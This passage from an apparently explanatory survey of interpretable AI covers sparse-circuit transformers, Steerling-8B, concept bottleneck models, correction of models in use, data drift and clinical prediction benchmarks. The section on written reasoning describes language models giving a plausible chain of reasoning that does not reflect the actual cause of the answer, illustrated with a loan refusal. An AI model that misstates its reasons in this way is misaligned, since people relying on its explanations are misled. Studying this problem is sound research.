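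Steerling-8B also lists training texts that resemble an output. Software finds these texts by searching for similar passages, so a listed text may not have influenced the model at all. Guide Labs' announcement describes them as the data that drove the output, which is a stronger claim than the company makes in its full paper.

### Removing most of the connections

OpenAI's approach makes the network simpler. A neuron in an ordinary transformer has connections to thousands of others and often responds to several unrelated things. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

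The researchers trained the models on Python code. After every training step, the software kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. It kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

The researchers then chose 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of parts, called a circuit, that could still do the task. They froze every other part at its average activity so that it could not respond to the input. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the parts in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the model depended on them.

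One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit for this task has 12 parts and nine connections.

1. An early layer computes two signals at each token. One is positive at any opening quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. When the text is about to end, a later layer uses the signal for any opening mark to find where the quotation began.
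3. It copies the other signal from that place. If the copied value is positive, the model writes a double mark, and if it is negative, a single one.

Tracing another circuit allowed the researchers to predict a failure. In Python, a list inside another list needs two closing brackets. The model detects a nested list by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Suppose two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, and the model writes two closing brackets whenever the average exceeds 0.1. After 40 tokens, the same two brackets give an average of only 0.05, so the model writes just one closing bracket. The real model did make this mistake on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers' short test lists might not have revealed it.

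### Why sparse models stay small

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues found that enlarging a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made it more capable and easier to interpret. But they have not kept the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than the roughly 8 billion weights in Steerling-8B.

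For a given total size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse, so these models do trade off performance against interpretability. Circuits for more complicated tasks are also less tidy. The four main parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace it without knowing the task in advance. They explained three circuits by hand, which took about a day each.

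OpenAI does not expect to build leading models this way. In his summary of the work (2025), Leo Gao proposes a fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, as a scientific tool. In another post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, he writes that having to train a new model is a downside, but that the clean circuits make it worthwhile.

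The team also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one as a way to try to explain it, with links that translate each model's internal activity into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activity, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. This result is preliminary. With this method, the sparse model would also be a separate explanation of an opaque model, and it might not match how that model really works.

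### Does a small circuit describe the whole model?

A circuit is useful only if the full model works the same way. *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the approach with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, clearly on two tasks and less consistently on a third. But the search for circuits could also find ones that misrepresented the model.

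In one test, Drori searched for a circuit that completes sentences with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, a rule that makes no sense in English. The search found a circuit with about 30 parts that followed this rule more than 95% of the time. A circuit for the sensible rule, which uses "he" or "she" instead, needed about ten parts. Apparently, freezing or removing enough of a network can make the rest do things that the whole network never did.

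Another test was to predict the final pronoun in sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". If the two people always have different genders, a circuit can succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model chose the right pronoun for 81% of sentences in which both people had the same gender, so it must have been using the first name. Many of the circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability in those sentences, because they had kept only the rule based on the second name.

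Drori blames the search for circuits, not sparse training itself. Drori also found most of these circuits by setting the unwanted parts to zero, whereas OpenAI's team froze such parts at their average activity. Drori suspects that using averages would have given more faithful but larger circuits, with about 100 parts for the choice between "he" and "she". OpenAI's correct prediction about long lists is better evidence than the size of a circuit, because it concerned the full model's behavior on inputs not used in the search.

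Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested individual weights instead of circuits in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They switched off one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". To test the rule on new text, the researchers switched the weight back on only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and switching the weight on everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

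By the strictest version of this test, 15% of the sampled nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had a reliable rule for when they matter, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary model. Drori's two models allow a fairer comparison because they have the same design and training data. The figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the ordinary one. Sparse training clearly helps, but at least 85% of the sampled nonzero weights in both sparse models had no reliable short description. Even a reliable rule for when a weight matters doesn't fully explain what the weight does.

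### Smaller designs: CB-LLM, Backpack and B-cos

Other teams have added readable parts to smaller language models. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) presents CB-LLM, which turns an existing model into one that classifies texts through named concepts. ChatGPT suggests concepts for each class, such as complaints for negative reviews. Another model scores how closely each text matches each concept, and a new layer learns to predict those scores. A linear step then turns the predicted scores into a class. On four datasets, CB-LLM was at most 0.6 percentage points less accurate than an opaque model, and on two it was slightly more accurate.

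CB-LLM nearly matches the opaque model's accuracy only with a correction that uses the texts' correct class labels. Without it, CB-LLM was about 1 to 5 points less accurate. Before training the concept layer, the software sets a concept's score to zero if the concept belongs to a different class from the text. For example, if a favourable restaurant review mentions a long wait, the score for "long wait" becomes zero because that concept is on the negative list, so the layer learns to ignore a complaint that is in the text. Some of the recovered accuracy may therefore come from scores that reflect the class as well as the named concept.

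Each classifier also needs its own concepts, and *Concept Layers* (2025) criticises the design as task-specific. Sun and colleagues also built a version that generates text, and they say it matches ordinary models. This version has a side channel without named concepts, which adversarial training limits.

A Backpack model gives each word several sense vectors, which are lists of numbers for different aspects of how the word is used. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) gives the formula

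o = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗⱼ C(xⱼ)ₗ,

where C(xⱼ)ₗ is sense l of word j and the weight αₗⱼ is never negative. The output layer turns the sum o into scores for the next word. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, point out that one can calculate exactly which words a given sense promotes, and that this never changes except in strength. If one sense of "bank" promotes "loan" and "money", it does so in every sentence. But a neural network chooses the weights, so the reason why one sense outweighs another stays hidden. The senses also have no names until someone looks at the words they promote.

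B-cos models change the basic calculation inside the network. An ordinary neuron multiplies its input x by its weights w. For weights of length 1, the result is the length of x times c, the cosine of the angle between them. According to the survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues, a B-cos unit instead computes

(length of x) × |c|^B × (sign of c).

With B = 2, an input with c = 0.9 gets a factor of 0.81, but one with c = 0.3 gets only 0.09. Training therefore pushes the weights to closely match the inputs that matter. For any one text, the calculation also reduces to a linear sum of each word's contribution. That sum is valid only for that text, because removing a word changes the angles and therefore the other words' contributions. Developers can convert an existing language model to this form with further training, and the survey reports that the converted model's explanations are more faithful.

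### Why written reasoning is different

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Nothing in ordinary training ensures that this text describes the computation behind the answer, even though it is easy to read and, unlike a list of topics, seems to contain an argument for the conclusion. The model produces it in the same way as any other text.

The chain influences the answer because the model takes it as input when it writes the next words. Changing a number in the middle of a calculation, for example, may change the result. But the model also receives the original question as input and can compute an answer from it without using the written steps. The question then acts as a side channel around the explanation, much like the unnamed features that bypass a concept layer.

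Suppose a loan officer asks a model to assess an applicant and mentions that a colleague expects a default. The model recommends refusal and writes that the applicant's income is too low. The officer can test this explanation by asking again without the colleague's remark, and then with the remark but a higher income. If only removing the remark changes the recommendation, the remark caused the refusal and the written reason, though plausible, was false.

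Guide Labs cites research from 2023 to 2025 on how a model can write a convincing chain of reasoning but reach the answer for entirely different internal reasons, or invent a plausible chain afterwards. In the company's terms, written reasoning fails the agreement test because the stated reasons don't reliably predict what will happen when someone changes them. Gao, Meng and colleagues similarly warn that models designed to explain themselves can give explanations that sound plausible but aren't faithful.

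Written reasoning can still help a person check an answer. For example, a mathematical proof is correct if every step follows, however the model found it. But someone reading a recommendation about a patient or borrower usually wants to know which facts the model relied on, and the text alone can't establish that. Steerling-8B could split the score of every word in its written reasoning into contributions from concepts. This would explain why the model wrote each word, but it wouldn't show whether the reasoning led to the recommendation.

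## Can a readable system be corrected or adapted while in use?

Someone who can see why a model gave a wrong answer may be able to fix the answer without retraining the model. Even a model that worked well at first may need to adapt, because patients, borrowers and record-keeping change. There are four main ways to correct or adapt a model while it is in use.

| Way of adapting | Who acts | How fast | What stays readable |
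|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying new examples as input | Whoever holds the records | Seconds | Whatever the design exposes, such as curves, but all of it may change |
| Correcting a concept score | The person handling the case | Seconds to minutes | Everything, and the change affects one case |
| Editing a curve or rule by hand | An analyst with an expert in the field | Minutes, plus time for checks | Everything, and the change affects all later cases |
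| Adding prototypes or updating online | Software that receives newly labelled cases | Seconds to hours | The new parts, and the old ones if they keep their meaning |

Liquid networks don't belong in this table, because their neurons change how quickly they respond while their weights stay fixed.

### Correcting one concept

Suppose a concept bottleneck model predicts pneumonia from a weighted sum of named signs on an X-ray. It gives "cloudy patch in the lung" a score of 0.1, and that sign has a weight of 2. With the other signs included, the log-odds of pneumonia are −1.0, or a probability of 27%. A radiologist sees an obvious patch and raises the score to 1. The sign's contribution rises from 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 to 2 × 1 = 2.0, so the log-odds rise by 1.8 to 0.8. The new probability is 1 / (1 + e^−0.8), or 69%.

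If the weight were 0.2 instead of 2, the same correction would raise the probability only from 27% to 31%. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) likewise reports that correcting concepts changed little on two image datasets where the concepts predict the answer weakly.

The correction changes no weights, so the model will make the same mistake on the next similar X-ray. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) adds a memory of past mistakes. When the network's internal description of a new case resembles a stored one, the software can warn the user or reuse the old correction. This saves work, but the comparison relies on an opaque network, so a user may not be able to tell why the software reused a correction.

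### How many corrections does it take?

Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured how the order of corrections affects the error rate on the bird photographs with 112 attributes. Halving the error rate took 43 corrections per photograph when they corrected attributes in random order, but 12 when they started with the most uncertain predictions, meaning scores closest to 0.5.

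Another way to choose is to estimate how much each check would change the answer:

(1 − c) × (change if the concept is absent) + c × (change if it is present),

where c is the concept's current score. For the cloudy patch, with c = 0.1 and a weight of 2, confirming that it is absent would lower the log-odds by 0.2 and finding it would raise them by 1.8. The expected change is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.36. A sign with the same weight and a score of 0.5 has an expected change of 1.0, so the radiologist should check that one first. Shin and colleagues apply the same idea to the predicted probabilities. It worked best on their skin images, although its advantage over random order was smaller there than the best method's advantage on birds.

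Even 12 corrections are a lot for one case, because a doctor who checks a dozen signs on every image has already done much of the diagnosis. Shin and colleagues therefore also consider sharing a fixed number of corrections across a batch of cases, so that hard cases get more.

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a larger test on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For each image, the software raised the score of every concept that the image's labels listed as present. Accuracy rose from 81.7% to 87.1%. This fixed 41% of the wrong answers and made 2.7% of the right ones wrong, or about 7.5 images gained and 2.2 lost per hundred. When the software instead raised the same number of scores for shuffled, incorrect concepts, accuracy was 81.1%, so the gain depended on what the concepts meant.

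In these tests, software simulated an expert who never makes a mistake by taking corrections from the dataset's own labels. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested corrections made by people. Across two studies, 705 participants classified either emails as fraudulent or legitimate, or sparrows as one of two species. Some could correct a model's six concepts. In the email study, these people mostly corrected concepts that the model had got wrong, but they classified 83% of emails correctly, the same as people who could see the concepts but not change them. Across both studies, the concepts helped only when the task seemed difficult, the concepts were easy to identify and people interacted with the model.

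### When corrections backfire

Corrections can make a model worse if its concept scores carry hidden information. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of jointly trained models dipped partway through as groups of concepts were corrected one after another, and attributes the dip to leakage. For example, a predictor that has learned to distinguish a bone-spur score of 0.71 from one of 0.74 loses that signal when someone replaces both with 1. It also receives a mixture of corrected and uncorrected scores that did not occur in training. Models with a penalty on extra information improved steadily with each correction.

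Noisy training labels can limit how much a model benefits from later corrections. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that a model trained on clean labels reached 99.8% accuracy with every concept corrected. Even with every concept corrected, a model trained with 40% label noise was less accurate than the clean model with no corrections. The noise probably also distorted the step from concepts to answer, so even correct concepts led to wrong answers. Small errors in the corrections reduced accuracy further.

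A model that responds well to corrections is also easier to mislead. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025), designs that depended more on their concepts gained more from right corrections but also lost more from wrong ones. In the pneumonia example, a radiologist who mistakes a shadow for a cloudy patch moves the probability by the same 42 points in the wrong direction.

### Editing a curve by hand

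An edit to a GAM changes every later prediction that uses the edited part. The 78-year-old pneumonia patient in the earlier example had a 21% predicted risk of dying, which included a term of −0.3 in log-odds for asthma. An analyst who knows that asthma is not protective can set that term to 0. The patient's predicted risk then rises to 27%, and every other patient with asthma gets the same 0.3 increase in log-odds, while predictions for patients without asthma stay the same.

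But setting the asthma term to zero is also wrong, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Setting it to +0.3 would give a risk of 33%, but the old records can't be used to check whether +0.3 is right, because intensive care lowered the risk recorded for patients with asthma. The number would have to come from medical judgement or another study.

The same pattern can also remain elsewhere in the model. If the table has a column for inhaler prescriptions, the curve for that column probably carries part of the asthma effect and still lowers the predicted risk. A pair term that combines asthma with age could do the same. An analyst has to look for all these copies and repeat the edit after every refit, because the software will learn the pattern again from the same records.

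People can edit rules and trees in the same way, as Bastani and colleagues did with their Pong tree. Exact equations describe how the ball and paddle move, so software could prove that the repair worked. No such equations exist for patients, so an edit to a medical model depends on the editor's knowledge.

### Correcting a language model's medical triage

A language model is harder to correct because it has no fixed list of signs that lead to an answer. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested four methods on medical triage, which means finding patients who need urgent attention. They used 400 short cases, of which 144 contained a hazard, such as a drug interaction or a risk of suicide. A doctor wrote 200 of the cases, including 132 with hazards. The other 200 were real messages about patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people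 with low incomes, and only 12 contained a hazard. Three doctors agreed on the right answers.

The models were Steerling-8B and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an opaque model of similar size from Alibaba. Each wrote a free-text answer, and software counted a hazard as detected if the answer contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". Steerling-8B detected 51 of the 144 hazards, and Qwen detected 65.

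To correct Steerling-8B, the researchers selected for each vignette the 20 named concepts whose strength differed most between detected and missed hazards. They set these concepts to fixed values between 0 and 1 while the model wrote its answer. They also tried values typical of detected hazards, and repeated some tests with random concepts. The results cover the doctor-written vignettes, where Steerling-8B had detected 47 hazards and missed 85.

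The other three methods used Qwen.

- A sparse autoencoder split the activity in a middle layer into 16,384 features, of which 3,695 were associated with hazards. The researchers set the 20 most relevant to their usual level in detected hazards, and then to twice that level.
- The "logit lens" shows which words each layer would favour if the model had to answer at that point. Words such as "911" and "ambulance" never came near the top. The ranks of these words differed most between detected and missed hazards at layer 22, so the researchers added the average difference in internal activity to the model's state there, a step called activation patching.
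- A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, distinguished hazards from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. The researchers then pushed the activity in layer 23, where the probe did best, from the average for missed hazards towards the average for detected ones.

| Change to the model | Misses fixed | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
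| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts set to high but normal values | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, activation patching at high strength | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, push in layer 23 at high strength | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Setting the hazard concepts to zero added 17 detections and removed 25, reducing Steerling-8B's total from 47 to 39. Changing random concepts had a statistically indistinguishable effect (p = 0.84). Zero was also the best of the fixed values, which is odd because removing concepts linked to hazards shouldn't help a model find hazards.

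At standard strength, activation patching and the push in layer 23 broke as many detections on Qwen as they fixed. At ten times that strength, the push gained 15 detections but left 60 of the 79 misses uncorrected.

### Why did concept steering fail?

Steerling-8B had little triage ability to build on, since it flagged 35% of the hazards but also 30% of the harmless cases. Nguyen (2026) notes in *Steering Interpretable Language Models* that it is a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. Qwen had been trained to follow them. The 51 and 65 detections therefore don't show that a readable design makes a model worse at triage.

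The answers were also unstable. After the researchers set random concepts to zero, Steerling-8B detected 38% of the hazards it had previously found and 31% of those it had missed, so its new answers were almost unrelated to its old ones. The study did not include a repeat run without steering, which would show how many answers change by chance.

Keyword matching adds more noise. An answer that recommends contacting "the patient's healthcare provider" may be right but doesn't match "call your doctor", so a change of wording can be counted as a lost detection. With a better list of phrases, Qwen's detections rose from 65 to 105 and Steerling-8B's from 51 to 62. Basu and colleagues point out that they used the same list before and after steering, but this doesn't remove the random changes in wording.

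The concepts themselves may be the main problem. Basu and colleagues describe them as medical, but Madsen and colleagues drew them from general web pages, computer code, mathematics and academic text, and most are topics. The selected concepts had an average strength of 0.053 in detected hazards and 0.051 in missed ones. A doctor could not have told from these scores that a particular answer was wrong, or which concept to change.

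Basu and colleagues instead argue that the concepts contribute too little to the output, because 99.92% of their strengths are below 0.01. This figure is weak evidence, since it still leaves about 27 active concepts per vignette, and the finished model is designed to use only 32 named concepts at each position. Changing the concepts broke half of all correct detections, so they did affect the answers, but they offered no control over whether the answers were right.

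The Qwen results also warrant caution. The researchers tested the push on the same hazards they used to calculate it. They reported its effect only on hazards, so it may also have caused false alarms. The probe's high score does not prove that Qwen had recognised the danger, because a probe on the first layer already reached an AUC of 0.964. Most hazards came from the doctor and most harmless cases from real messages, so knowing only who wrote a vignette would give an AUC of 0.83. The autoencoder had only the 400 vignettes to learn from, and editing random features had no effect either, so the autoencoder edits may have been too weak.

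The study tested automatic correction, so no doctor reviewed individual answers to decide which concept was wrong. Even so, it is a warning that reading a model and controlling it are different things. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) found the same in an image model in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*. They scored 65,536 autoencoder features on how well a named concept described each one and how well changing it steered the output. They found that 19% were above average on both, 20% were readable but hard to steer, and 25% were steerable but hard to read.

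### The developers' steering tests

Guide Labs steers Steerling-8B by adding a concept's embedding to the transformer's internal state over several layers, so later layers can process it before the model chooses a word. Basu and colleagues, by contrast, replaced concept scores in the last step. Guide Labs also adjusts the strength for each concept, because the same strength affects some concepts far more than others.

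Madsen and colleagues tested this on 72 random concepts. Another language model gave each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for its quality. The harmonic mean of the two averages is low if either average is low.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| After main training, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After main training, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
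| After main training, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Finished model, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After the main training run, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the developers steered the model. They traced this to the lack of such steering in training, so in the last stage they injected concepts and trained the model to activate the matching score and favour words that express the concept. Steering improved, but its harmonic mean is still no better than the earlier model achieved with a plain description in the prompt. In a separate test on 100 concepts with 20 prompts each, Nguyen reports that steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered quality from 1.633 to 1.371.

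Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) applies concept control to harmful requests, such as how to build a bomb. One method suppresses the concepts behind a harmful answer. Another copies the pattern of concepts from the sentence "I cannot help with that" onto the new request. The share of harmful answers fell from 80% to 29%, a larger reduction than training a similar-sized model on 10,000 corrective examples achieved. The post does not report how often the same controls would make the model refuse harmless requests, the equivalent of the broken detections in the triage study.

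These results don't contradict the triage study, because they come from easier tasks. Steering can change the subject of a text or force a refusal, but in triage the answer has to depend on the patient. Strengthening a concept such as "medical emergency" in every case would at best produce more alarms for both sick and healthy people.

### Keeping up with change

A tabular foundation model can adapt without any change to its weights if someone replaces old records in its input with recent ones. This is quick, but even recent records describe the past. BeyondArena's tests showed that pretrained models often do poorly on data from later periods.

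In *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) trained a version of TabPFN to handle relationships that change over time. Their program generates tables from causal rules, as for the original model, but lets some of the rules shift over time and attaches a date to every row. For example, the effect of income on default might be 0.5 in one year, 0.6 in the next and 0.7 in the third. A network trained on millions of such tables learns to continue the trend, so for the fourth year it predicts as if the effect were closer to 0.8.

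On eight artificial datasets, the model's AUC for later periods was 0.844, compared with 0.749 for the best alternative. On ten real datasets it tied, at 0.822 against 0.820. Calibration on the real data improved more clearly, with the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies falling from 0.083 to 0.062. Helli and colleagues acknowledge that real changes are more complex than their invented ones. They also call the model a black box, because a user can't see which trend it has detected.

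Campos, Rocha and colleagues ran a longer test in *Beyond Single-Objective Accuracy*, using data on 67,267 patients in Brazil's national kidney records from 1997 to 2015 to predict who would die within the year. For each test year, they retrained three tree-based methods on the previous ten years of data and gave the foundation models a sample from the same ten years as input. The table shows F1, which is high only if a model identifies most deaths and most of the deaths it predicts occur, and calibration error, which is better when lower.

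| Model | Average F1, 2007–2015 | F1 in 2015 | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, retrained | 0.238 | 0.164 | 0.180 |
| LightGBM, retrained | 0.247 | 0.178 | 0.177 |
| Random forest, retrained | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.089 |
| TabPFN | 0.221 | 0.103 | 0.215 |
| TabICL | 0.222 | 0.109 | 0.263 |
| Drift-Resilient TabPFN | 0.316 | 0.212 | 0.240 |

Drift-Resilient TabPFN was the best at identifying deaths, even though it received at most about 3,000 examples of each outcome and the tree models trained on more. Its probabilities were among the worst calibrated, which was not the case in its developers' tests. Part of the reason may be that Campos and colleagues trained every model on equal numbers of deaths and survivals. If the true death rate is 10%, this balancing alone can turn a 10% risk into a predicted 50%. Small differences in the table are unreliable, because elsewhere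 the paper gives a different 2015 score for the drift-resilient model, 0.279.

The fall in 2015 happened because data collection broke off early, which lowered the recorded death rate from about 10% to 4.2% and left many treatments missing from the records. When Campos and colleagues blanked out 11 medication columns for the 2015 patients, all five standard models improved. TabPFN's F1 rose from 0.141 to 0.201. The models had relied on links between medication and death that no longer held after the recording changed.

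None of the models in this comparison was readable, so the researchers had to use post-hoc explanations to look for the problem. With an EBM, an analyst who knew about the change could have flattened the 11 medication curves. Nobody has tested whether that would have kept an EBM accurate on these data. An analyst also can't tell from a model's readable parts why the data changed. Subtracting 0.93 from an EBM's constant would match its average prediction to the new death rate of 4.2%. But if patients were still dying at the old rate and the registry had stopped recording some of the deaths, the adjusted model would underestimate their risk.

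Many analysts hold back the most recent months of data to choose a model's settings, which leaves only older records for training. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, found that even a random split of the available records works significantly better for neural networks. Adding inputs that describe trends and seasonal cycles helped further.

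### Do the explanations stay the same after an update?

Because many models may predict about equally well, updating a model can change the reasons for its decisions without changing its accuracy. A lender who refits a rule list every month might refuse an applicant in March for high debt and in April for a short credit history, even though the applicant's record has not changed. The same can happen with models that learn in context each time someone supplies a new table.

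Prototype networks seem well suited to gradual updates, because a new class only needs new prototypes. Angelov argues in *Explainable-by-design Deep Learning* that such systems can learn new classes in real time from a few examples, without full retraining, but gives no measurements. However, further training also changes the opaque layers that compare images. A prototype that used to match woodpeckers' heads may start to match red leaves, while the user still sees the same picture of a head.

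*ICICLE* (2023) discourages old prototypes from acquiring new meanings as a network learns new classes in stages. For each image from a new stage, the software finds the area that most resembles an old prototype and penalises changes to the network's response to that area. This penalty also restricts how the network can change to learn the new classes.

A GAM makes the changes from an update easier to find. An analyst can plot the old and new curves and ask why, for example, the contribution of age 80 to the log-odds has risen by 0.5. KernelICL predicts from similar past cases and has no curves to compare, so an update is harder to review for anyone who has to approve it, such as a regulator of medical devices that change after sale.

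## When is a task-specific opaque model the better choice?

A hospital, for example, can train a task-specific opaque model on its own patients and test it on the one decision it supports. Such a model may predict better than a general one, and good test results may justify trusting it even if nobody can follow its computation.

### Forecasts from hospital records

In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared specialist and general language models on five predictions: whether a patient will die in hospital, how long the stay will last, whether the patient will return within 30 days, how serious the patient's chronic illnesses are, and whether the insurer will reject the claim. They trained their specialist model, Lang1-1B, which has a billion weights, on web text and notes from NYU Langone Health, a New York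 hospital system, and then on notes with known outcomes. The test notes came from 2024, later than any of the training notes.

Without training on outcomes, both general and specialist models had AUCs of only 0.37 to 0.72 on every task except predicting deaths. After that training, the specialist model Lang1-1B beat the best off-the-shelf general model by 0.017 on deaths and by 0.237 on rejected claims. The general models included GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights. Lang1-1B also beat two general models trained on the same outcomes, by 0.036 to 0.068. One of them was 70 times its size, but the researchers only had enough memory to train a small set of added weights in it.

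The advantage did not come from restricting the model to one task. The table shows Lang1-1B's AUC after different kinds of outcome training.

| Trained on | Return within 30 days | Death | Length of stay | Chronic illness | Rejected claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each task separately | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| All five tasks together | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Rejected claims only | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.87 |

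One model trained on all five tasks matched five separate models to within 0.01. The gain came from using the hospital's own notes and outcomes. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) likewise finds that a language model predicts better after learning from what later happened to patients.

*REACT-LLM* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2025) gave 15 language models the records of intensive-care patients as text and compared them with six conventional models trained on several thousand patients. On one of the two datasets, the best language model for predicting deaths, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an AUC of 0.870, compared with 0.909 for XGBoost. For predicting return within 30 days, no language model exceeded 0.523, barely better than guessing, while logistic regression reached 0.733. More recent language models have done better on some outcomes.

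### Where general models caught up

MedJev is a general language model with 9 billion weights that returns probabilities for fixed answers instead of writing text. Lee, Sha and colleagues (*MedJev*, 2026) built it from Qwen3.5-9B and gave it no labelled examples of the tasks below, while XGBoost received up to 1,000 per task.

| Outcome | MedJev AUC | Qwen3.5-9B AUC | XGBoost AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
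| Death in hospital | 0.926 | 0.899 | 0.902 |
| Return within 30 days | 0.671 | 0.650 | 0.684 |
| Stay longer than 7 days | 0.688 | 0.664 | 0.719 |
| Admission, predicted on arrival in emergency | 0.745 | 0.756 | 0.809 |
| Admission, predicted two hours later | 0.742 | 0.769 | 0.824 |

The general model and XGBoost did not differ significantly on deaths or on returns within 30 days, but XGBoost was clearly better at predicting admissions. A plausible reason is that medical texts widely describe the signs that a patient is dying, whereas admission also depends on the individual hospital's available beds and usual practices.

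The limit of 1,000 training examples handicapped XGBoost. The database contains more than 265,000 admissions for training, and about 2.2% of the patients died, so a sample of 1,000 includes only about 22 deaths. MedJev also benefited because its developers had adapted it on notes from the same hospital database. But Qwen3.5-9B came within 0.003 of XGBoost at predicting deaths without that adaptation.

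The comparison therefore mostly concerns hospitals with few labelled cases. XGBoost matched MedJev at predicting admission after about 100 labelled examples when the prediction was made two hours after arrival, and after about 200 when it was made on arrival. For predicting death, it still had not matched MedJev after 1,000. MedJev, the general model, also needed some local data. It predicted an average risk of death of 31%, but 2.6% of patients died. A correction with two adjustable numbers, fitted to 50 labelled patients, reduced the average gap between predicted and actual risk from 0.29 to about 0.03.

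Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, asked GPT-5.6-Sol how long cancer patients would live. They compared its predictions with those of random forests adapted to survival times, trained separately for each of five cancers in two groups of patients. In one group, the forest's average error was lower than GPT-5.6-Sol's for lung cancer (2.16 years against 2.35) but higher for prostate cancer (6.58 years against 5.52).

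But GPT-5.6-Sol was worse at ranking patients by risk for every cancer in both groups. For prostate cancer, its c-index (a measure similar to AUC that uses survival times) was 0.75, compared with 0.82 for the forest. A model can give sensible typical survival times and still be poor at telling patients apart. That might be enough for a patient who wants a rough estimate, but a hospital deciding whom to treat first needs to rank patients accurately.

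### Diagnosis, images and loans

The gap is smaller when the task is advising on a case rather than predicting a hospital's records. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared Doctorina, a clinical AI system, with doctors and general models on 149 primary-care cases. For choosing diagnostic tests, Claude Opus scored 90.3 out of 100, Doctorina 89.4 and doctors 66.9. For initial treatment, the scores were 86.6, 83.7 and 61.2. The differences between Opus and Doctorina are within the margin of error. The choice of general model mattered more, since Gemini scored 72.1 and 62.9. *BRIDGE* (2025) tested 95 language models on clinical text and found no overall advantage for medical models. The highest-scoring medical model, MedGemma-27B, ranked 14th.

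Specialist models seem to keep an advantage on medical images. *Super-Generalist* (2026) reports that general models still do worse at tasks that require finding and locating fine details of a lesion. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) also notes a gap on medical tasks. It compares general and medical models from the same family, so differences in size or age are less likely to explain the gap.

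In the comparison of lending models by Baesens and colleagues, pretrained models for tables had the highest AUCs, though their lead over CatBoost may be negligible. In BeyondArena, models fitted to each table still led on data with many rows and new cases from later periods, which is the kind of data large lenders have.

### Appendicitis at two hospitals

*Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (Bateni and Abdolali, 2026) combines the two kinds of model in a system for children with suspected appendicitis. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, turns a written description into a table of 36 values, such as temperature and white blood cell count. Software discards impossible values, and XGBoost predicts the risk. The researchers trained XGBoost on 580 children from a hospital in Regensburg, Germany, and tested the system on other children from that hospital and on children from Düsseldorf.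 The language models in the table below diagnosed the children directly from the description.

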